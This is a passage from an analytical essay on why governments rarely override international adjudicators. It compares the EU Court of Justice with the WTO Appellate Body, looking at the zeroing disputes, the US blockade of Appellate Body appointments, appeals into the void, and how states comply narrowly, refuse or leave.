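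They explain this by the risk that governments will not carry out a controversial ruling. Governments have to coordinate to enforce a ruling, but any of them can fail to implement it by doing nothing. Division among governments can therefore protect a ruling from override while making it less effective. The study suggests that a high override threshold may not be enough to make judges bold. It does not refute Larsson's argument about governments' positions on specific legal issues, because it covers only one field and measures division over European integration in general.

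Other studies suggest that the judges do not simply retreat when governments object. Using data from 1998 to 2011, Schroeder found in *Risking precision* that the court was unwilling to leave important questions about integration unanswered when governments' positions differed from its own. In *Negative references to amicus briefs in judicial reasoning*, Lindholm, Naurin and Schroeder studied judgments in which the court openly rejects legal arguments submitted to it. They suggest that a court might do this to make its case law more precise, strengthen its legitimacy and press states to comply.

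This work has complicated the original dispute without settling it. Judges could rule against governments but limit how widely the ruling applies, or answer a question clearly while carefully addressing the governments' arguments. A study that records only who won would miss these differences.

### Whether treaty rulings are bolder

If the voting model is right, judges should rule more boldly when they interpret the treaties than when they interpret legislation. The Gothenburg coders recorded what kind of law each issue concerned, so researchers can compare how strongly the judges respond to governments in each category, though judges who respond less to governments do not necessarily rule more boldly.

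Suppose judges adopt "More Europe" readings of directives 60 percent of the time when few governments object and 40 percent when many do. For the treaties, the figures are 50 and 45 percent. The judges respond less to government opposition on the treaties, as the override theory predicts. But if both levels of opposition are equally common, they adopt "More Europe" readings slightly less often overall on the treaties (47.5 percent) than on directives (50 percent).

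The "More Europe" category also records only the direction of a ruling, not how far it goes. A ruling that a patient can claim for spectacles bought abroad belongs in the same category as one that applies market rules to every hospital in Europe. These data therefore cannot show whether treaty rulings are bolder than rulings on legislation. A measure like Hermansen and Šadl's would be more suitable, but researchers would have to compare rulings on similar subjects. Otherwise, treaty rulings might look bolder only because the treaties use more general language.

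Even sorting rulings by threshold is difficult. In *Laval*, the judges interpreted both a directive on posted workers and the treaty article on the freedom to provide services, and the two have different override thresholds. The Gothenburg coders used combined categories for issues like this, but when they recoded a sample, they disagreed about the type of law in 13 percent of the issues.

Judges who expect governments to rewrite a directive may base their decision on the treaty instead. A comparison of rulings based on treaties and directives could then find more opposition to the treaty rulings because judges chose the treaty in cases where they expected opposition.

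## Why WTO members never overrode the Appellate Body

WTO members can override a ruling without unanimity. Under Article IX:2 of the WTO agreement, three-quarters of them can adopt a binding reading of WTO law, called an authoritative interpretation. On the voting model, the Appellate Body's rulings should therefore be less secure than the EU court's readings of the treaties. Yet Lamp (2025) reports in *Arrested norm development* that in the WTO's first 30 years, members adopted no authoritative interpretations and never proposed one in response to a ruling.

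### From the loser's veto to automatic adoption

Before 1995, panels heard trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. A panel's report took legal effect only if the GATT's members adopted it by consensus, so any member, including the losing one, could block it. Some governments objected to the result, some to the panel's reading of the rules, and some to both.

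In 1988, during the negotiations that later created the WTO, the European Economic Community admitted that letting a losing party veto a ruling made that party the judge in its own case. But without a veto, it said, a party might be bound by obligations it had never accepted.

The negotiators tried to solve the problem by separating disputes from interpretation. For disputes, they introduced negative consensus, which made adoption of reports almost automatic. They also created the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard appeals in groups of three. They reserved authoritative interpretations for the WTO members collectively.

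This gave a government that disliked a ruling much more to do. Under the GATT, it only had to object when the report came up for adoption. In the WTO, the same objection has no legal effect, so the government must start a separate procedure. Lamp adds that it must also propose its own interpretation and persuade other members to support it, whereas under the GATT it could just reject the panel's interpretation.

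### The override routes

Article IX:2 sets out a two-step procedure for interpreting the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. The council that oversees the agreement first recommends an interpretation. The Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, or the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, can then adopt the interpretation by a three-quarters majority. Zhou and Gao (2019), in *‘Overreaching’ or ‘Overreacting’?*, point out that the majority is three-quarters of all members, so a government can help defeat a proposal by staying away.

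The other route is an amendment under Article X. Most amendments need only two-thirds of the members, and Zhou and Gao find it illogical that interpreting a rule can take more votes than changing it. But an amendment that alters members' rights binds only those that accept it. Members that gained from a ruling could therefore refuse an amendment reversing it and argue that the old rule still protected them.

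Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator in the 1980s and 1990s and later a deputy director-general of the WTO, told Lamp that the United States had wanted the Article IX procedures to be unusable. He said that the United States and some of its allies feared developing countries would use their numbers to undo the agreements. The drafts are consistent with his account. The December 1991 draft gave members the authority to interpret the agreements and made majority voting the normal way to decide. The final text made consensus the normal way instead. It also added the three-quarters threshold, the requirement for a recommendation from the council, and the rule that an interpretation must not undermine the amendment procedure.

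Stoler was recalling events from decades earlier, and the drafts show that the procedure became harder but not why. If he is right, though, the United States helped make it harder to reverse rulings that it later opposed.

### How zeroing works

The rulings that most angered the United States concerned a calculation called zeroing. A company dumps a product when it exports the product for less than its "normal value", usually the price in the company's home market. If dumping injures an industry in the importing country, that country may charge an anti-dumping duty of up to the difference between the two prices, known as the margin of dumping.

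Suppose a company sells a chair for €100 at home and exports four of them at different prices.

| Chair | Home price | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €80 | €20 | €20 |
| 2 | €100 | €90 | €10 | €10 |
| 3 | €100 | €110 | −€10 | €0 |
| 4 | €100 | €120 | −€20 | €0 |
| Total | €400 | €400 | €0 | €30 |

Without zeroing, the expensive chairs offset the cheap ones, so there is no dumping and no duty. With zeroing, the authorities count the negative differences as zero, so the margin is €30 on exports worth €400, or 7.5 percent. In other cases, zeroing only makes an existing margin larger. For example, if the fourth chair had sold for €100, the margin would have been 5.3 percent without zeroing and 7.9 percent with it.

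The US government defends zeroing as a way to measure actual dumping. A manufacturer that loses a sale to the €80 chair is not helped by another buyer paying €120. But the company in the table faces a duty even though it charges the same average price abroad as at home.

The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It describes three ways to compare home and export prices: average with average, individual with individual, and, under certain conditions, average home prices with individual export prices. Members could therefore argue about whether the agreement allowed zeroing at all and whether a ruling on one method applied to the others.

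### EC – Bed Linen

The first ruling went against the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called in the WTO. India had challenged EC duties on its bed linen, although it was using zeroing itself when it brought the case. In March 2001 the Appellate Body held that the EC could not use zeroing when it compared averages with averages.

The EC, the United States and Canada were all major users of anti-dumping duties, and all three had believed that zeroing was legal. Their reactions to the ruling were very different:

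- The EC said it was surprised and concerned but would comply promptly. It also offered to review its other anti-dumping duties, which the ruling did not oblige it to do, and expected other members to give up zeroing too.
- Canada expressed concern at first but came to accept the ruling. According to a former Canadian official, John O'Neill, it strengthened the position of Canada's softwood lumber exporters, who faced American duties, against that of its steel industry, which wanted protection from imports.
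- The United States expressed "grave concerns" and never accepted the ruling.

Some observers think the EC reacted as it did because long experience with the Court of Justice had accustomed European governments to judges who developed the law. Lamp reports this as speculation, and one former EU official he interviewed agreed with these observers.

Canada then challenged American zeroing in a dispute over softwood lumber, while its own customs officials were still zeroing. It won, and in later years the Appellate Body extended the prohibition to the other methods of comparison. By the time the United States realised the judges would not change their position, the other two large users of zeroing had become its opponents.

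### The negotiations of 2007–08

Members were also negotiating over zeroing in the Doha Round, the trade talks that began in 2001. In June 2003, the Friends of Anti-Dumping Negotiations, which included Japan, Brazil and Korea, proposed an explicit ban. The *Bed Linen* ruling already supported their position, but it covered only one method of comparison.

In June 2007 the United States proposed an amendment that would have allowed zeroing in all circumstances. That November, the chair of the negotiations proposed allowing it in some circumstances and prohibiting it in others. This compromise would have restored part of what the United States had lost, but many opponents saw it as giving up a right the Appellate Body had already recognised. In July 2008, 19 members, including China, Japan and Brazil, issued a joint statement on the anti-dumping negotiations. Opponents of zeroing relied on the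 Appellate Body's rulings to support their position.

The Doha talks collapsed later that month over agriculture, so we cannot know whether members would have agreed on a compromise, though Lamp thinks it unlikely. He found no evidence that the United States ever considered seeking an authoritative interpretation instead.

### Paying twice

In WTO negotiations, a government that wants a rule changed normally offers a concession in return, such as a lower tariff. Before *Bed Linen*, the opponents of zeroing would have had to offer the United States concessions to give it up. The ruling shifted that burden to the United States, which then had to offer them concessions to get zeroing back.

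Suppose, for example, zeroing is worth 50 to the United States and harms exporting countries by 30. Before the ruling, the exporters would offer at most 30 for a ban and the United States would demand at least 50, so zeroing would remain legal. After the ruling, the United States could offer 40 to be allowed to use it again, and both sides would gain.

| | United States | Exporting countries |
|---|---|---|
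| Before the ruling, zeroing is legal | 50 | −30 |
| After the ruling, zeroing is illegal | 0 | 0 |
| The United States pays 40 to restore zeroing | 10 | 10 |

The deal would restore the original rule but leave the United States 40 worse off than before the ruling. American officials believed they had already made concessions in the negotiations that created the WTO in exchange for the right to use zeroing. A former EC negotiator recalled them protesting that they were now expected to make further concessions for the same right.

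The countries that gained from the ruling could keep the benefit without giving anything in return, which trade negotiators call "banking" a concession. O'Neill explained that Canada would have welcomed an explicit ban on zeroing if it had to give up nothing for it, adding, "But we're not paying." The ruling had become what Scharpf calls the default condition, so the countries that liked it could wait.

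On the figures in the table, the United States should still have made the concessions, since 10 is better than nothing. Perhaps it did not because the concessions needed were too large. O'Neill thought they would have been "horrendous", and if zeroing hurt the exporters more than it helped the United States, no concessions could have satisfied both sides. The United States also hoped for years that the Appellate Body would reverse itself, which would have required no concessions. It may also have worried that making concessions to undo one ruling would encourage other members to seek similar rulings.

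Lamp relies partly on interviews with a few former officials, some conducted two decades after the *Bed Linen* ruling. The accounts of American thinking come partly from European and Canadian negotiators. But the public record supports the main outline of this history, including the EC's offer to comply, Canada's switch of sides and the opposition to the American amendment.

### How much the threshold mattered

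Creamer and Godzimirska (2016), in *Deliberative Engagement within the World Trade Organization*, argue that members did not use authoritative interpretations largely because of deadlock and consensus decision-making. This seems right in general, but it does not show whether members could have reversed the zeroing rulings if they had been willing to vote.

In March 2001 the WTO had 140 members, so an authoritative interpretation needed 105 votes. The EC had 15 votes, one for each of its member states, so the EC, the United States and Canada had 17 together and would have needed 88 more. Every other member that spoke about zeroing when the WTO adopted the report, including India, Brazil and Japan, welcomed the ruling. Most members probably had no strong view, so the three might have won many of them over with concessions on other issues, but they never tried.

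By July 2008 the WTO had 152 members, and any 39 of them could block an interpretation by voting against it or staying away. The 19 members that had signed the joint statement were too few to do this alone, but they would have had 46 votes if the EU, which now had 27, had sided with them.

The United States had almost no allies on zeroing, so it would probably have lost a vote under the three-quarters rule and might well have lost under a simple majority too. In the voting model, a ruling that only one member wants to change is safe under any threshold above half. The zeroing dispute is therefore weak evidence that a ruling can survive when most members dislike it.

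The habit of deciding by consensus did make a reversal harder. If members had been willing to vote, the United States could have focused on winning over the EU and then outvoted the 19, as long as few other members opposed it or stayed away. Under consensus, it had to satisfy all of them.

No rule prevented members from voting, but according to Lamp, they have never taken a contested vote on anything since the WTO began. In 1999 the EC sought an authoritative interpretation of the rules on dispute settlement and was prepared to put it to a vote. The United States blocked the attempt, arguing that the EC was asking for an amendment. Because the United States had resisted a vote it expected to lose, it would have found it awkward to demand one on zeroing. Winning that vote would also have made it easier for other members to outvote the United States later.

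A better example of an unpopular ruling that survived is the Appellate Body's decision, in a dispute over asbestos, that panels could accept unsolicited submissions from outsiders such as campaign groups. Lamp says a large majority of members rejected this ruling, yet nobody proposed an authoritative interpretation to reverse it. If three-quarters of the members were opposed, the formal voting threshold cannot explain why the ruling stood. The habit of deciding by consensus might explain it, because a single supporter of the ruling could then block a reversal. But members may also have thought the issue too minor to justify the effort.

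The different attitudes towards judges help explain why nobody tried to reverse the zeroing rulings in 2001, when the three large users still agreed about what the text meant. The EC thought that accepting unwelcome rulings was part of having a court, while the United States thought it should not have to bargain to regain a right it already had. As a result, neither was willing to make concessions to get an override.

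For zeroing, the three-fourths threshold in Article IX:2 seems to have mattered less than how members' interests were distributed and who had to make concessions to win an override. The habit of deciding by consensus made an override harder, but even without it, the United States would have needed many more allies than it had.

### The Doha declarations of 2001

Members can agree on interpretations when there is enough pressure. In November 2001, eight months after *Bed Linen*, the Ministerial Conference in Doha adopted two texts that came close to being authoritative interpretations.

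The first concerned TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries and campaign groups had argued that its patent rules made medicines too expensive. Ministers declared that members should interpret the agreement to support public health and access to medicines. The second text dealt with developing countries' complaints about various WTO agreements. For example, governments must leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it, and ministers specified that this normally meant at least six months.

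Neither text followed the Article IX:2 procedure, because the responsible councils had not recommended either one. But the Appellate Body later treated the second text as a "subsequent agreement", which the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account.

The Doha texts show that a large membership could reach consensus, but not that it could use consensus to reverse a ruling. Both texts settled questions before the Appellate Body had ruled on them, so no member had to give up something it had already won. On Lamp's reading, the declaration on medicines merely reaffirmed existing rights, which made it easy to accept. Developed countries also had a reason to agree to the second text, since they wanted developing countries to accept a new round of trade negotiations.

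### What happened to the committees after US – Tuna II

The WTO's committees looked like a more regular source of guidance. Officials from member governments meet there to discuss matters such as food safety and product standards, and sometimes adopt recommendations by consensus.

In 2012 the Appellate Body decided *US – Tuna II*, a Mexican challenge to American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. It used a decision of the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade to determine what counted as a relevant international standard. It treated the committee's decision as a subsequent agreement on the grounds that every WTO member belonged to the committee, that they had adopted the decision by consensus, and that the decision dealt specifically with the terms in dispute.

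The United States said it was disturbed by this and warned that committees would find it harder to adopt anything. Later events partly bore this out:

- In 2014, members disagreed about whether a list of good regulatory practices needed a disclaimer saying that it had no legal effect. China cited *US – Tuna II* as the reason for its concern.
- In 2018, the chair of the committee on food safety and animal and plant health reported that everybody thought a catalogue of available procedures was extremely useful. The committee still could not adopt it, because members disagreed about a disclaimer.
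- A working group on anti-dumping practice held its first meeting after the ruling in October 2012, with no papers and no discussion. It met for the last time in 2015. Officials later continued the conversation elsewhere, on the understanding that they would produce no documents and keep no minutes.

The working group is the most striking example, because a similar group in the 1980s had written recommendations that later became part of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. But the newer group had already failed to agree on two sets of recommendations, in 2001–04 and 2006–08, so the ruling may have ended a process that was already struggling. A former WTO official told Lamp that such recommendations ended as a direct result of the legal weight given to them.

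The Appellate Body gave members another way to influence its rulings when it took the committee's decision seriously. Governments then became more cautious about what they agreed to, because officials who had been comparing practices were now, in effect, negotiating law. Any adjudicator that looks for its members' wishes in their informal discussions risks making them more cautious in the same way.

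### Whether the Appellate Body overreached

The US government's main complaint was that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers. The WTO's dispute rules say that rulings cannot "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the US government, set out the US case in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020).

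Zeroing is one of USTR's main examples. USTR argues that nobody agreed to a ban, since the EC and the United States both used zeroing before and after the WTO agreements, and Japan did not challenge the American practice until the end of 2004. It also says the Appellate Body kept changing its reasons. In the softwood lumber case, the judges relied on the words "all comparable export transactions", which apply only when authorities compare averages with averages. From these words they developed the idea that a dumping margin must cover the "product as a whole", a phrase that does not appear in the agreement. They later used that idea to prohibit zeroing under other methods.

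USTR also applies the judges' reading of "product" to the tariff rules. If the word always means the product as a whole, a country could charge more than its maximum tariff on some shipments as long as it charged less on others. No one reads the tariff rules this way. The comparison shows that the judges needed a better reason than the word alone, although "product" could still mean different things in the two places.

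The strongest American argument concerns the standard of review. The Anti-Dumping Agreement requires adjudicators to accept a national authority's interpretation of a provision if it is permissible, even if other interpretations are too. The Appellate Body held that the agreement did not permit zeroing at all. Yet by USTR's count, five WTO panels disagreed with the Appellate Body's interpretations, which suggests that the American reading was at least reasonable.

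Some of USTR's other evidence is weaker. USTR says that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and that by some estimates up to 90 percent of the disputes they pursued led to a finding against the United States. Governments tend to pursue cases they expect to win, so a high rate of defeat does not show that the judges were biased or mistaken. The report is also the argument of a party to these disputes, not a neutral assessment.

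Responding to earlier versions of the American complaint, Zhou and Gao argue that WTO rules are often ambiguous and that the usual methods of interpretation can support several readings, so a losing government's disagreement does not prove that the judges made new law. They suggest asking instead whether a ruling serves the WTO's basic function, which they describe as restraining protectionism while leaving governments free to pursue other legitimate aims.

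Zhou and Gao apply this test to rulings on product regulations. *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012) concerned a US ban on flavoured cigarettes that was meant to discourage young people from smoking but exempted menthol. The ban affected clove cigarettes from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones. The US government said banning menthol could burden the health system with millions of people in withdrawal and create a black market. The judges were not persuaded, because ordinary cigarettes would still have been available. Zhou and Gao think the ruling targeted the discrimination without preventing the United States from reducing youth smoking.

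USTR objects that under the Appellate Body's approach, a regulation can break the rules merely because it affects one country's exports more than another's, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Zhou and Gao's test does not fully resolve this objection, because a ruling could restrain protectionism and still impose an obligation that members never accepted. Judges applying the test would also have to rely on a theory of what the WTO is for, which is the kind of discretion the US government wanted to take away from them.

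Zhou and Gao do not defend the zeroing rulings, and their argument from ambiguity would do little to support them. Where the text of the Anti-Dumping Agreement allows several readings, adjudicators must accept the national authority's choice among them. The American case therefore looks stronger on zeroing than on product regulations.

The two sides agree that members failed to supervise the Appellate Body. Zhou and Gao trace the American complaint to the lack of an effective political check on rulings. USTR says the problem grew worse mainly because members did not restrain the judges. If Stoler is right, however, the United States had helped make the main tool for restraining them unusable.

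A mistaken ruling would have mattered less if later panels had been free to ignore it. Formally, a WTO ruling binds only the parties to the dispute, but the Appellate Body insisted that panels follow its interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. In April 2019 a panel departed from the Appellate Body's case law and accepted zeroing in another dispute over Canadian lumber. Canada appealed that June, when the Appellate Body was running out of judges because the United States had been blocking new appointments since 2017.

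## What states do when they cannot override a ruling

The United States would have needed around a hundred allies to undo the ban on zeroing through an authoritative interpretation, but it could stop the Appellate Body on its own. Nobody withdrew the interpretations the United States objected to, but once the body had too few judges to hear appeals, a government that broke them could avoid the consequences.

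A high override threshold makes it hard for members to reverse an interpretation collectively, but it does not stop a single member from disabling the adjudicator, disobeying it or leaving. This is the main difficulty for the argument that such a threshold makes rulings permanent.

### How one member stopped the Appellate Body

Most decisions in WTO disputes are nearly automatic, but the choice of judges is not. In *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, Van den Bossche (2021) traces the crisis partly to this difference. As a former chair of the Appellate Body, he is also defending his own institution.

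| Decision | Rule | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a ruling | Negative consensus | The ruling takes effect |
| Replace the interpretation behind it | Three-quarters of members, in practice consensus | The interpretation stands |
| Appoint a judge | Consensus, with no possibility of a vote | The seat stays empty |

The first two rules protected the judges' work from an unhappy member, but the third let that member get rid of the judges. They served four-year terms, renewable once, and each renewal also needed consensus, so a member that objected every time could empty the body within four years.

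The United States first opposed the reappointment of individual judges. In *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a report for the US Congress, Hart and Murrill (2021) describe how the Obama administration declined in 2011 to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his opinions. Members later filled both seats. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and on 11 December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needed to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

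In October 2019, other members drafted a decision that kept the Appellate Body but addressed US concerns about how it worked. The United States rejected the draft as insufficient and, according to Van den Bossche, made no specific proposal of its own.

WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that by November 2026, 132 members were sponsoring a proposal to start filling the vacancies, and it failed for the 102nd time. An authoritative interpretation needs the support of 125 of the 166 members. The sponsors could therefore change the meaning of most WTO rules, at least in theory, but they cannot appoint a judge.

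### Appeals that nobody hears

Under the WTO's dispute rules, a panel report cannot take effect until any appeal against it is over. The Appellate Body has no members, so a government that loses can block the report by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". This restores the veto that losing governments had under the GATT.

In January 2026 a WTO panel upheld China's complaint about American tax credits for clean energy and recommended that the United States withdraw them by October, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed in February while still blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. In an earlier case involving far more trade, a panel ruled in 2020 against American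 tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, Do Hyun-jung (2026) reports in the Korean daily *Herald Business*. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs.

Other governments have also appealed into the void, including Indonesia in 2022, after it lost to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports. The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

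The void also harms the United States, which created it. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, and its opponents can now escape rulings in the same way. India did so in November 2019, when it appealed a ruling on export subsidies that the United States had won. The other side may also retaliate without waiting for a final ruling, which EU law has allowed the Commission to do since 2021.

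WTO members brought 39 new disputes in 2018 but only five in 2020. The number has since partly recovered, and *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest in six years. In March 2026 the director-general said that over the previous two years members had let five panel reports take effect without an appeal and had settled eight other disputes themselves (EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). So some losing governments still accept rulings that they could block.

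In *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the legal scholar Robert Howse finds that panels formed since the Appellate Body stopped functioning still treat its case law as implicitly authoritative. One panel began with the Appellate Body's approach to food safety rules as if any panel would have to. The United States has therefore not obtained the interpretations it wanted, though it can now ignore the existing ones.

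### Working around the veto

Some WTO members have rebuilt the appeals system among themselves. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) describes the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which nineteen members announced in April 2020. They agreed to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. WTO rules already allowed this, so nobody outside the group had to consent.

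By April 2026 the arrangement covered 61 members and 60 percent of world trade, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting of 21 April* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Its arbitrators had decided only two appeals. The director-general argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure of success, because members have also promised not to appeal into the void against each other. That seems fair, but the promise does not bind the United States, which has not joined and says the arrangement repeats some of the Appellate Body's worst practices.

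Another idea is to appoint judges by majority vote. The Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints them, can decide only by consensus, but the General Council has the same members and can vote. In 2017 the law professor Pieter Jan Kuijper proposed that the General Council take over the appointments, arguing that the consensus rule was written for normal situations and the blockade was an emergency. Opponents reply that whenever the General Council deals with disputes, it is legally acting as the Dispute Settlement Body, so the consensus rule still applies. Geraldo Vidigal, another trade lawyer, argues that such a vote would undermine the rule of law it was meant to preserve.

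Members are also reluctant to set a precedent for voting. The proposal would restore a court, but the United States, its most important opponent, could refuse to recognise the new judges and might not obey their rulings.

WTO members have made little progress on reform by consensus. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) says reform talks at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, produced no meaningful outcome, and that nobody has reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body told ministers there that many members wanted to resume work "once the time is right", according to EIN Presswire's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*. A General Council meeting in October also ended without decisions on reform, as McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

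Later that month, members discussed making panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void without reviving the Appellate Body, so it might suit the United States better than a revival. But amending the dispute rules also requires consensus, so any government that values its ability to appeal into the void can block the change.

### Ignoring a ruling or obeying it narrowly

Any government can also leave the adjudicator alone and not carry out its ruling, although the consequences vary. In the WTO, the winning side can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. In 1998 the EU lost a case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. It kept the ban, and the United States imposed duties on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2009 the two sides agreed on a settlement that gave American producers a larger quota for hormone-free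 beef.

Sometimes failing to comply with a ruling costs a state very little. In 2000 a panel found that American copyright law wrongly let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. Arbitrators valued the damage to European rights holders at about €1.2 million a year, and the United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years. It still has not changed the law. In July 2026 its regular status report on the case was addendum number 247, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). The EU thanked the United States and asked to resolve the case soon. The EU also presented its own addendum number 210, on a ruling about genetically modified crops that it has not satisfied.

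These cases are unusual. According to Van den Bossche, governments complied in more than 80 percent of the disputes in which they had to withdraw or change a measure. That figure covers the years when the Appellate Body still worked and does not measure how much each government changed.

A government can comply with a judgment in the case at hand without applying it to others in the same position, which the political scientist Lisa Conant calls "contained compliance". Suppose the Court of Justice holds that a pensioner was entitled to an extra €500 a year, and 100,000 others are in the same position. Paying everyone would cost the government €50 million a year. If it pays only those who sue, and 2,000 do, the ruling costs €1 million a year. The Court's interpretation still stands, but most of the people entitled to the money don't receive it. The German finance ministry tried something similar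 after *Lütticke*, but failed because German tax courts would not cooperate.

Governments may also wear an adjudicator down. In *Hirst* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's ban on voting by nearly all convicted prisoners violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. Britain later offered to let a small number of prisoners vote, such as those on temporary release, and in 2018 the governments that supervise compliance accepted this as enough. The court never abandoned *Hirst*, but Britain satisfied the ruling by conceding much less than critics had expected.

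### National courts that refuse

EU rulings depend on national judges, who can obstruct them. Germany's Constitutional Court announced in 1974 that it would review European law against German basic rights until the Community protected those rights adequately. It suspended this review in 1986 because European judges had since developed protection that it considered adequate. The threat may therefore have helped to change European law without the German judges striking anything down.

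Germany's constitutional judges later claimed two further powers. They would check whether European institutions had exceeded the powers Germany had given them, and whether European law violated the core of the German constitution. In a 2010 case, *Honeywell*, they limited the first power to obvious and serious breaches, and promised to let the Court of Justice rule on the question first.

The German judges used this power in May 2020. The European Central Bank had been buying government bonds, and the Court of Justice had upheld the programme. The judges called the Court's reasoning incomprehensible and declared that both institutions had exceeded their powers. They gave the central bank three months to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases went on. The Commission started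 proceedings against Germany and dropped them in December 2021, after the German government affirmed the supremacy of EU law.

Denmark's Supreme Court went further in *Ajos* (2016), because its refusal decided who won the case. The company Ajos had dismissed a 60-year-old employee without severance pay, relying on a Danish law that denied it to workers who could draw a company pension. The Court of Justice held that this was age discrimination, which a general principle of EU law prohibited. It said Danish judges therefore had to set the law aside if they could not interpret it consistently with that principle.

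Eight of the nine Danish judges disagreed, holding that the act by which Denmark joined the Community did not give this unwritten principle priority over Danish law in a dispute between private parties, so Ajos did not have to pay. The practical effect was small, because the Danish parliament had already removed the exclusion for future cases. The Court of Justice's interpretation also remained law in the other member states. Governments can't count on their highest courts to refuse to apply a ruling, because those courts are independent of them.

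### Leaving and threatening to leave

Any member of the EU or the WTO can withdraw. Britain left the EU in January 2020, partly because supporters of withdrawal wanted to end the Court of Justice's authority over British law. They largely succeeded, but Britain also lost its place in the single market. The other 27 members remained bound by the same case law. Even in Britain, most courts at first had to keep following European judgments from before the break, although the Supreme Court could depart from them.

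Threatening to leave is less risky than leaving and can achieve more, since it may persuade the other members to change the rules for everyone. Scharpf noted that de Gaulle and Thatcher both changed Community policy this way. But de Gaulle's gains concerned national vetoes and farm policy, and Thatcher's best-known gain was a rebate on Britain's budget contribution. Neither got direct effect or supremacy reversed. Threats work better in disputes over money, because governments can divide it, than against a legal principle that all their courts apply.

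President Trump also threatened in 2018 to withdraw the United States from the WTO if the organisation did not "shape up". Withdrawal would have ended American exporters' rights to low tariffs in other countries. Blocking the appointment of judges turned out to be a better option because it removed the threat of an unwelcome final ruling and left those rights formally in place.

### Pressure on judges to correct themselves

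Governments that can't amend a treaty can still tell the judges what they want. In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter saying that the European Court of Human Rights had stretched the convention too far in some migration cases and made it too hard to expel foreigners who commit crimes. The head of the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, replied that nobody, including governments, should use the court as a weapon.

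In December 2025, 27 of the organisation's 46 members signed a statement with similar complaints, but every member must agree to amend the convention. The ministers chose to prepare a political declaration on migration and the convention, and planned to adopt it at their meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, in May 2026. Such a declaration cannot oblige judges to decide a case differently, but governments can use it to show them that many states are unhappy. Governments use observations in Luxembourg in much the same way, though a declaration is more public and covers a whole line of cases.

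An earlier campaign gives some idea of what this can achieve. In the Brighton Declaration of 2012, governments asked the court to leave more decisions to national authorities. They also agreed to add this principle to the convention's preamble, but the change took until 2021 because every member had to ratify it. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten studied the court's most important judgments and found that, after Brighton, more of the dissenting judges accused their colleagues of quietly retreating from earlier protections.

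This evidence is indirect, because dissenting judges have reason to exaggerate how far the majority has moved, and the court may have changed for other reasons. If the dissenters were right, though, pressure can change the interpretation itself, which none of the other routes does. But the judges still decide, and they can give governments less than they asked for or reverse course later.

### Why the EU court lasted and the Appellate Body did not

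A single EU government could also block the appointment of a judge to the Court of Justice, because the governments appoint judges "by common accord". But under the court's statute, a judge stays in office until a successor takes over, so blocking a candidate leaves the old judge in place. Blocking candidates for the WTO's Appellate Body left seats empty, although judges whose terms had ended could finish appeals they had already started. This practice was one of the United States' complaints. EU governments also have a reason not to block each other's candidates, because each government puts forward its own.

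A government that wants to disregard the Court of Justice will also often face its own judges, who apply European law in ordinary lawsuits. These judges can rebel, as in *Ajos*, but they have mostly cooperated. WTO rulings lack this support. American law does not let private parties challenge a measure in court for violating WTO rules, and the Court of Justice usually refuses to let them do so in Europe. Enforcing a WTO ruling therefore depends on what governments are willing to do to each other.

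In the EU, a government that wants to be free of the Court of Justice must normally give up the single market. The United States did not face this choice with the WTO, because it could disable the Appellate Body and remain a member. The losses from leaving an organization protect its adjudicator only if members cannot escape the adjudicator's rulings while staying in.

The concentration of power mattered in a similar way, because every WTO member could veto a judge but few could withstand the pressure that would follow. Van den Bossche mentions only one objection to a proposed candidate before 2017. Taiwan opposed a Chinese nominee in 2008 but gave way, and she joined the Appellate Body. The United States, by contrast, has held out for years against more than 100 governments. Smaller members also find it hard to make the United States obey a ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American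 restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not lift the restrictions. No EU member is as dominant among its partners as the United States is in the WTO.

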